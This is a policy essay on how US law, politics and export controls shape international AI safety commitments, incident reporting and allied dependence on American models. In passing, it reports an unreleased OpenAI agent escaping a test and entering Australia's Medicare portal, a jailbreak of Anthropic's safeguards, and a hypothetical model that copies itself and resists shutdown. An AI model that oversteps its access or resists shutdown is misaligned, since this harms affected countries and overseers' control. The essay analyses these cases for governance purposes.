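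American stocks slipped on the first trading morning after Amodei's essay, because slower AI development could mean fewer orders for chips and construction materials. Investors have a lot at stake. Anthropic itself was preparing a stock market listing expected to exceed $2 trillion when Amodei published the essay, according to The New Indian Express. The market also matters to Trump politically. In his UN speech, he boasted that American stock markets had set 80 records in 12 months, according to Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*.

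The industry is also a major driver of the American economy, as Gulf News notes. Three days before the UN speech, Trump vowed not to allow the industry's "destruction" over fears he considers unjustified.

Slowing the industry down would do less economic harm than destroying it, though. Suppose, for illustration, that AI added 1% to an economy of $30 trillion, or $300 billion a year. A slower pace would forfeit only part of that, while the attack on the internet that Amodei fears could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The comparison would be crude even with better numbers, because the gain would go largely to Americans, while the damage is one man's estimate and would fall on many countries. A president who doubts the estimate and expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution will see little reason to give up any of the gain.

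Leaders of the companies that would lose from restraint can make their case to the president in person. Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended the White House dinner for Xi in September. Huang has been particularly active. The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* reports that in 2025 the government lifted restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, shortly after Huang paid to have dinner with Trump at his Florida club. The timing doesn't prove that the dinner changed the policy, but few supporters of an AI treaty get a similar chance to lobby the president.

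Voters are pressing the government to restrain the AI industry, though not clearly through international rules. Before the midterm elections in November, many opposed new data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education. The results showed that supporters of both parties opposed unlimited construction. Someone who objects to a data centre's noise and pollution may have no opinion about a duty to warn Australia. Trump's easiest response is to make companies pay local communities, as he recommended on 20 November, but this would not help other countries.

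### National interest or industry influence?

American officials say they resist international AI rules to protect the national interest, by which they mean a lead over China. Many critics think they are protecting the AI industry. Either motive would lead officials to resist a treaty that would slow American developers, so that resistance can't show which explanation is right, and their other decisions are more useful for judging between the two.

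| Decision | Prediction if the aim is a lead over China | Prediction if industry gets its way | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Refuse | Allow | Allowed some older chips, held back the newest |
| Common testing standards | Accept only if China is bound too | Accept, if developers have the influence | Rejected new global structures |
| Treatment of Anthropic | Support a leading developer unless it is a danger | Leave it alone | Labelled it a security risk and delayed a model |
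| American data centres abroad | Limit them | Let companies choose the site | Trump said he would not allow them |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI | Little reason to object | Little reason to object | Voted against appointing it |

Chip sales are the best evidence of industry influence, but the resulting policy is a compromise. In November 2025 Trump ruled out selling Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, regardless of what Huang wanted. A year later he said that only older chips should go to China and that he would accept selling none. In his cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured sales, while Bessent was more hawkish. Trump also argued that selling is in the national interest because China will otherwise make the chips itself. Selling chips can therefore serve both Nvidia's profits and one theory of how the United States can stay ahead.

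The dispute over common standards shows that "industry" is too broad a term. Competing developers may accept a slower pace if their rivals must slow down too. Nvidia sells to all of them, so it would lose sales even if the rule applied equally to every developer. A government that listened mainly to Altman and Amodei would have been friendlier to the proposals at the Security Council than one that listened mainly to Huang.

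Neither explanation easily accounts for the government's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the administration stalled the release of its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. An industry that controlled policy would hardly have allowed this. Concern about hacking might justify the delay, but treating a leading American developer as a security risk is hard to reconcile with trying to win a race. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Trump singled out Amodei by name in a post about the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

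His position on data centres is equally inconvenient for the companies. On 20 November he announced penalties for those that try to build abroad. The policy would keep computing power in the United States, but it is hard to reconcile with the administration's Action Plan, which called for exporting complete American AI systems, including hardware, to allies.

The vote on the UN panel is the most revealing case because the panel has no power over governments, so it can't slow an American company or help China overtake it. The vote is easier to explain if the administration dislikes global bodies in general and wants to make decisions itself. The same preference would account for its treatment of Anthropic, its orders about data centres, and its willingness to make a deal with Xi that it refuses to discuss with the UN.

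This explanation is attractive partly because it was developed after the events, and it explains little about chips. But events in the next few months could test it. If it is right, the administration should be willing to accept arrangements that it can interpret and leave on its own, such as a bilateral warning channel, and should continue to resist any with an independent secretariat or majority voting. If the administration rejected a bilateral duty that was easy to meet because companies complained, industry influence would look more important.

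### Would the United States do better by writing the rules?

The Medicare breach is evidence against the claim that existing powers are enough. American officials had all of those powers in June 2026, yet OpenAI had no clear duty to tell them or Australia about the breach. The Department of Justice can't investigate or prosecute an intrusion that only the developer knows about. Kratsios's advice that each country should regulate for its own people doesn't solve this either, because Australia can't send inspectors to San Francisco.

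Critics also think the policy strengthens China's position in the bodies that worry the administration. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* notes that the word "governance" rarely appears in the Action Plan, and then mainly in passages about countering Chinese influence. According to Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, the administration treats partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line. Fu's warning at the Security Council about being forced to take sides was well suited to persuade governments that feel treated this way. Just Security describes China's plan as an effort to build common standards and a widely recognised framework for safety.

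The administration gave a better answer in the Action Plan than Trump gave at the UN. It told its diplomats to use the American position in international bodies to argue vigorously for rules that favour innovation, which requires taking part in the drafting. The United States voted against the UN panel, but the panel went ahead anyway.

A more basic objection is that the country with most of the industry has the most to gain from writing the rules. American companies will have to follow some set of rules wherever they do business. The EU already has its AI Act, and Australia plans a reporting law for 2027. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards. If the United States drafted a common standard first, it could base that standard on tests its own agencies and companies already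 use. American developers would have one reporting procedure to learn, and Chinese competitors would have to meet the same standard to sell in the same markets.

Other governments would probably accommodate American preferences. The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention did so on the question of private companies, even though the United States was not a member of the organisation and had not promised to ratify the treaty.

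The administration's best answer is that it can set standards through sales. If most countries run American models on American chips, they will adopt American technical practices without a treaty. This is plausible for software interfaces and security features, which come with the product, but much less so for AI preparedness. A hospital in Manila that buys an American model doesn't gain the right to be warned when another model escapes from a laboratory in California. Market power also won't commit China to anything, as Trump seems to recognise when he proposes guardrails with Xi.

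Even if the United States wrote the rules, other governments would expect it to accept the same duties, and a standard that began with incident reports could later grow into limits on development. American negotiators could reduce that risk by insisting on a narrow text that members could expand only by unanimous consent. They would also have to persuade their partners that the United States will keep its commitments after the next election. This is harder because the United States signed the Convention in 2024 but has not ratified it.

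## How American law and politics limit what the country can promise

An American president who wants to reassure foreign governments has to agree terms with them and then find enough support at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. Negotiators for each country look for a deal at the first level, and at the second they each need approval from legislators, interest groups and others who could block it. The deals that would win approval at home form a country's win-set, and two countries can agree only on a deal that is in both win-sets.

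Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict an AI agreement is, and a foreign government would not sign anything below 4. In the US Senate, 51 of the 100 members would accept a strictness of up to 6, but the strictest agreement that 67 would accept is a 3. If a simple majority were enough, any deal from 4 to 6 would work. If the agreement needs two thirds of the Senate, no deal is possible, even though a majority of senators would accept one. Because only the president can negotiate for the country, a president who would accept nothing stricter than a 2 also rules out a deal, whatever the Senate thinks.

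A small win-set can help a negotiator, who may get better terms by truthfully saying "my Senate would never pass that," and the countries that wrote the Council of Europe's AI convention did make room for American preferences. But a small win-set also makes a government more likely to sign in good faith and then fail to deliver. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating.

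International deals can also change which policies are politically possible at home. Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Each government had a faction that already wanted the policy it promised but was too weak to get it adopted alone. Members of Congress who want AI companies to report incidents might likewise win votes more easily if other countries offered their own reports in return.

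### Three ways to make a promise

The president negotiates treaties but can ratify them only if two thirds of the senators present consent. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people got 61 votes and fell five short, even though its drafters had modelled it partly on American law. An agreement can therefore fail in the Senate even if it requires little change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats from January 2027. If every senator voted, an AI treaty would need votes from at least 11 Republicans.

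Executive agreements are binding under international law but do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can approve one by a majority in each house, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement, or authorise a whole class of them in advance. Presidents can also make some agreements alone, using powers they already have. Executive agreements are by far the most common kind of binding agreement. Between 1939 and 1989 the United States concluded about 11,700 of them and 700 treaties.

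A president acting alone could promise that a federal agency will share its test results with Australia, or that someone will answer an emergency line at night. But the president needs a law that lets the government demand incident reports from OpenAI before promising that the company will provide them. The Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that if a treaty obligation is not already enforceable in American courts, a president cannot make it enforceable there without Congress.

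The third route is a non-binding statement, which officials can agree on in a few days and a later president can ignore. Nobody has a complete count of these statements, partly because the government had no general duty to report them to Congress until 2023. Nearly everything the United States has agreed with other governments about AI takes this form, including the New Delhi declaration.

### Commitments that later presidents reversed

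Other countries have seen how quickly American policy can change after an election.

| Commitment | How the United States made it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI safety | President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department set it up after an announcement in November 2023 | The department renamed it and changed its mission in June 2025 |
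| Paris climate agreement | President Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote | The country left on 4 November 2020, returned on 19 February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026 |
| World Health Organization | Congress authorised membership in 1948 | Trump gave notice in July 2020, Biden cancelled it in January 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026 |

The 2023 order included the closest thing the country has had to a federal reporting duty for frontier AI. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, to require companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, how they protected the resulting models, and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finished it when Biden left office. The order lasted less than 15 months,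 and even if a future president restored it, a later one could revoke it again.

Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change in name and purpose came seven months after the United States launched an international network of safety institutes. CAISI's new duties included guarding against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. It kept its role in testing models, so foreign partners still had an office to work with.

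No statute establishes CAISI, so its mission is largely up to the commerce secretary. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill of June 2026 would have established CAISI in law, under a director who would oversee assessments of both American and competitors' systems. Under the bill, a secretary could still have chosen a director who disliked working with foreigners, but could not have abolished the office without Congress.

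### What companies have to report

The federal government's ability to warn other countries depends on what AI companies must tell it. No federal law requires a frontier developer to publish a safety policy, let the government test a model, or report an AI incident as such. As of August 2026, the only AI legislation the current Congress had passed was a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes and other intimate images without consent, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

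Several states have gone further. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*.

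OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach under either California's or New York's law. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states generally require actual harm before an event counts as a critical incident, and the breach caused no death, injury or loss of property. If the deadlines had applied and run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the breach, a report would have been due by 27 August under the 15-day limit or by 15 August under the 72-hour limit. The actual report came on 10 September.

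A report to California goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law allows officials to share it with the federal government and other parts of the state government, but does not mention foreign governments. California can regulate most of the leading developers because they are based there. But the Constitution forbids states from making treaties, so California can't give Australia a binding promise to pass on what it learns from them.

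State rules can still influence other countries in less formal ways. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance worldwide. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging in the states and abroad that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks. A company that already prepares one for California has less reason to object when another government asks for one.

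### The fight over state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In June 2025 Senate Republicans proposed making some broadband funding conditional on a ten-year freeze on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to identify state laws they considered too burdensome and to propose a federal law that would override them, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws.

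An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that only Congress could create a national framework that preempts, or overrides, state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu does not oppose preemption in principle and would accept a federal standard that sets a minimum and lets states go further.

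There is a good case for a national standard, which would give foreign governments one authority to deal with and developers one definition of an incident. But if federal law removed the state rules before creating equally strong ones, the United States would have even less information to share. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

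### What the 2026 order asks for

Bullock dates a change in the White House's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the National Security Agency to use secret tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

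The order rules out using this scheme as the basis for mandatory licensing or approval of models. It sets up a clearing house for finding and fixing software flaws, but it does not ask developers to report incidents, nor does it direct agencies to warn other countries. Its tests concern hacking, so it also leaves out models whose main danger is that they could help people with biological weapons.

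In September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary but left room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

In practice the government has more influence than these texts suggest, because companies want to stay on good terms with it. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a proposal to require government approval for new models would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. That influence may protect Americans, but it is a poor basis for a promise to other countries, because a foreign government can't tell what would happen if a company refused or the next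 president lost interest.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, three substantial proposals were before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
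| Who checks models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for new models | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Must meet government standards before internal or outside use |
| Most useful thing for Washington to offer abroad | Incident reports and audit findings | An assurance that no covered model comes out without approval | Its own test results, incident reports and enforceable limits |

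The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counted any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt, and treated stolen or leaked model weights the same way. That definition is better for international warnings than either state's, and it might have covered the Medicare breach.

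The July bill's definition of a frontier model was less useful because it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. The new regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. Unless the threshold changes, the United States could promise to share every report it received and still miss many important incidents.

The MONITOR Act would license advanced models. The US government could then tell other governments that a model had passed a legally required review, which would help countries that cannot test it themselves a lot. But a licence to release a model would not have covered the unreleased models behind the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions.

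The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It also includes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Of the three, only this bill would give the government a general legal means of carrying out an agreement with China to slow development. The original FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work, but only if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", according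 to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

A commerce secretary who could impose a limit under the SAFE AI Act could presumably also relax it, so China would still be relying on whoever held the office to keep it in place. The bill's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, six months before the next president takes office.

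The definitions in a fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, may be too narrow to cover the incident that inspired it. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a shutdown. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, while OpenAI's model was unreleased and escaped from a test.

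### Whether any of them can pass

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-wrote the June draft with Trahan, split it into 11 bills for different committees. The House Science Committee approved its share over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

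Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and voters have given them a reason to act on AI. In one exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI because they want to keep control of the subject.

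The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two thirds of both houses to override him. With every seat filled and everyone voting, that means 67 senators, the same number as for a treaty, and 290 representatives. Democrats have won at least 259 House seats. A modest bill that Trump would sign is therefore much more likely to become law than a strong one he opposes. Incident reporting is a plausible subject for such a bill, because OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting law in Australia.

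### Does a difficult vote make a promise more credible?

Defenders of the American system can argue that its promises are more reliable because they are hard to make. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, which almost always means support from both parties, and that support should outlast one president. The Senate approved the Panama Canal treaties in 1978 with 68 votes, one more than they needed. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against them, but he kept them as president, and the United States handed over the canal on schedule at the end of 1999.

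The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found in 2019 that American treaties tended to last longer than executive agreements. The Senate vote may not be why, since presidents may choose treaties for commitments that both parties already support. Either way, a foreign government could reasonably take a successful vote as a sign that the commitment will last.

But leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. The Constitution does not say who can end a treaty, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a president needs the Senate's permission to leave one. In practice, presidents have left without it. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with 88 votes and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with 93, and presidents withdrew from them in 2002 and 2019. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had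 approved in 1992. Foreign governments therefore have to wait for a difficult Senate vote and still can't be sure the next president will stay in the treaty.

Presidents can sometimes win the votes they need by making deals with other politicians. *The Ratification Premium* examines how leaders seen as soft on rivals do this. To get the New START nuclear treaty through the Senate in 2010, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex. A president with a tough reputation may have to concede less, just as Richard Nixon's record of anti-communism protected him when he went to China in 1972. By this reasoning, Trump is unusually well placed to get an AI agreement with Xi through the Senate. Republicans would find it hard to accuse him of surrendering to global regulators, and he would need only 11 of them if all the Democrats agreed.

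An ordinary law may be a firmer basis than a treaty for a duty to warn other countries, because a president can leave a treaty by sending a letter but can't repeal a law without Congress. If a federal law required developers to report incidents, a president could make executive agreements to share the reports with Australia, Britain or China without asking the Senate. A successor who disliked those agreements could end them, or enforce the law half-heartedly. But companies would still have a legal duty to report, and a later president could start sharing again without building a new reporting system.

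## Countries that depend on American AI

Australia would receive American incident reports only as long as the US president wanted to share them, and it depends on the United States for the AI itself in much the same way. Most countries are exposed to accidents and attacks involving frontier models that they have no power to inspect. Many also want to use those models, because their banks and hospitals need to find flaws in their software before criminals do and their businesses don't want to fall behind foreign competitors.

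Uppsala University (2026) describes two unattractive options for mid-sized economies. A country can adopt foreign models and accept that the state controlling them may restrict the service, hold back the best capabilities or steal data. Or it can limit its use of AI and risk falling permanently behind, economically and militarily. In June 2026, several American allies had their access to foreign models suddenly restricted.

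### The June 2026 export-control order

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and other dangerous tasks. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, went only to trusted partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department to suspend access to some of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Gold, in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites a report that the company would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, Anthropic had no workable way to separate users by nationality, so it cut off all customers from the affected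 models. Its older models stayed available.

National Law Review (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons. The executive order that Trump had signed ten days earlier ruled out mandatory licensing under its voluntary scheme, but the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence. One of Gold's sources said that officials preparing the order had discussed banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft.

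The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Amazon had reported the problem to the government, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. The jailbreak it had reviewed amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. This had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied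 to every developer. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

There is a reasonable case for the order. If officials believed that hackers could unlock one of the world's best tools for breaking into computers, waiting for a full investigation would have been risky for foreign networks as well as American ones. The order also showed that the US government can get a commercial model switched off worldwide within hours, which is a useful power in an emergency. But nationality is a poor test of who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, American criminals would have kept their access and British officials would have lost theirs, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards.

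The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners it approved. Fortune (2026) found few rules and little transparency in how the administration chose which models to restrict.

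On 19 June, a week into the shutdown, an OpenAI agent running on an unreleased model entered Australia's Medicare portal. The order had cut Australians off from another American company's best model but did not protect them from OpenAI's.

### What the allies did next

The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) points out that the order covered Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy on the same terms as everyone else, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. The immediate economic damage was small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) notes that the models were too new for any European company to have built its business around them. A future shutdown could come after companies have relied on a model for years.

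European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that he also called the episode a "shared challenge". His response was mild, given that the order had shut out every EU citizen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to meet G7 leaders five days after the order.

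Governments that depend on American AI have a reason to avoid quarrels with Washington, because if it required licences again, it could approve them country by country, or even bank by bank. This effect is hard to measure, since a government that kept quiet for fear of losing access would be unlikely to admit it. The record since June is mixed. Of the six allies, Canada and Germany were among the first to sign a joint demand for mandatory testing in September, while Britain, France, Italy and Japan were not. Britain has a lot to lose because it tests American models before release, but it also had its own plan to pursue common standards through the G20.

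The order's effect on national AI programmes is easier to see. Regnier said the order showed why Europe needed more "technological sovereignty". *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that on 7 July the Commission acknowledged, in a plan on cybersecurity and AI, that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who can use them. French and German intelligence agencies were already working with European companies by 19 June. Such partnerships usually take more than a week to arrange, so the order probably strengthened an existing trend.

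European researchers disagreed about how far Europe should go in building its own AI. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Uppsala University's memo similarly proposes that countries it calls "AI bridge powers" pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with the United States in frontier models. He would secure access to American models through contracts linked to investment in data centres, and back those contracts with credible trade threats.

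Countries that want to build their own AI face large obstacles. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral, the leading French developer, had fallen far behind in two years, and that Europe lacked big data centres and the electricity to run them. Countries other than the United States and China together had about two thirds as much AI computing power as China in early 2025, and Chinese developers are only months behind the American frontier. A pooled effort therefore isn't hopeless, but the computers belong to many owners, who already use them for other things.

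Röttger's plan is cheaper, but a guarantee of access would be reliable only if it came from the US government. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it within hours, as any American company would have to, regardless of its contracts with foreign customers. Trump's penalties for building data centres abroad also make it harder for Europe to offer sites in exchange for access.

A new frontier developer would give its sponsors a model that the US government couldn't switch off, but it would also add a competitor to the AI race and another place from which a dangerous model could escape.

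### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, tried a diplomatic approach on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three non-binding demands, addressed to companies, governments and UN members. On 9 November, leaders from France, Norway, Finland and three other countries took up some of its ideas in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

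| Who should act | What the September signatories demanded | What the November signatories promised |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks | To disclose known risks, help qualified outside evaluators and build ways to shut models down |
| Governments | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise in every region | To develop a common framework for evaluation, strengthen incident alerts and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm across borders |
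| UN members | To explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | To study a mechanism for international cooperation on incidents |

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the September statement neither creates an agency nor sets thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate both, and the thresholds would be harder to negotiate because they determine whose models are scrutinized.

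The list published at the launch has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Later reports counted 21 or 22 countries, perhaps because some counted names. The statement remained open to new signatories. France was not on the first list, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still listed it as absent a day later, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India.

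France then hosted the November meeting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries signed the resulting declaration: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France were among the 20 countries that had signed in September. The other 15 did not sign the November text at its launch. British and Japanese leaders and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

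The second declaration added ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) also reports that the signatories agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository, which would help countries that can't test models themselves. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency specified no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

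Some governments are also acting at home. By October, Norway was preparing a national strategy for AI safety (Urke 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*).

### Access to the European market

The EU has a stronger tool than a declaration, because American companies want to sell there. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the July version of the American FRONTIER Act, so it covers more models.

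The Commission has been able to enforce these duties under the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, says that the Act is also set to become law in Norway, which is not an EU member.

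Countries have more leverage when they share a rule than when each sets its own, because a company pays much of the cost of compliance only once. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $2 million in each of ten countries, and complying with a testing rule costs it $5 million, however many of them adopt the rule. If only one country adopts it, the developer is better off leaving that country. If three adopt it, the developer gains $1 million by staying in them, and if all ten adopt it, the developer gains $15 million.

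But each country loses something if the developer leaves. If the model is worth 3 to each country, a government's threat to exclude it is believable only if that government values the rule at more than 3. In June, Europeans experienced what exclusion would be like. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI companies and keep out those that can't meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A government with no good substitute would find it hard to cut off its own hospitals and businesses. A competitive European model would make the threat more credible, which is a reason to have national programmes even if their models never lead the field.

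Control over market access also has little effect on models that a company doesn't sell. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the EU would have had little power over an internal model like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

### Planning for a crisis that starts abroad

Countries can prepare for incidents even if they can't prevent them. Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that this isn't enough.

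The framework assigns a minister, a coordinating department and a plan to each type of hazard, but AI isn't a listed type. Officials would probably fall back on the plan for cyber incidents, defined as events affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. If a chatbot coaches someone through making a biological weapon, no such event has occurred. If a model copies itself and resists shutdown, the harm comes from the model's behaviour, but the cyber plan is for compromised systems. Officials might then call the wrong people and spend the first hours deciding who was in charge. The Medicare breach did fit the definition, because the agent read non-public files.

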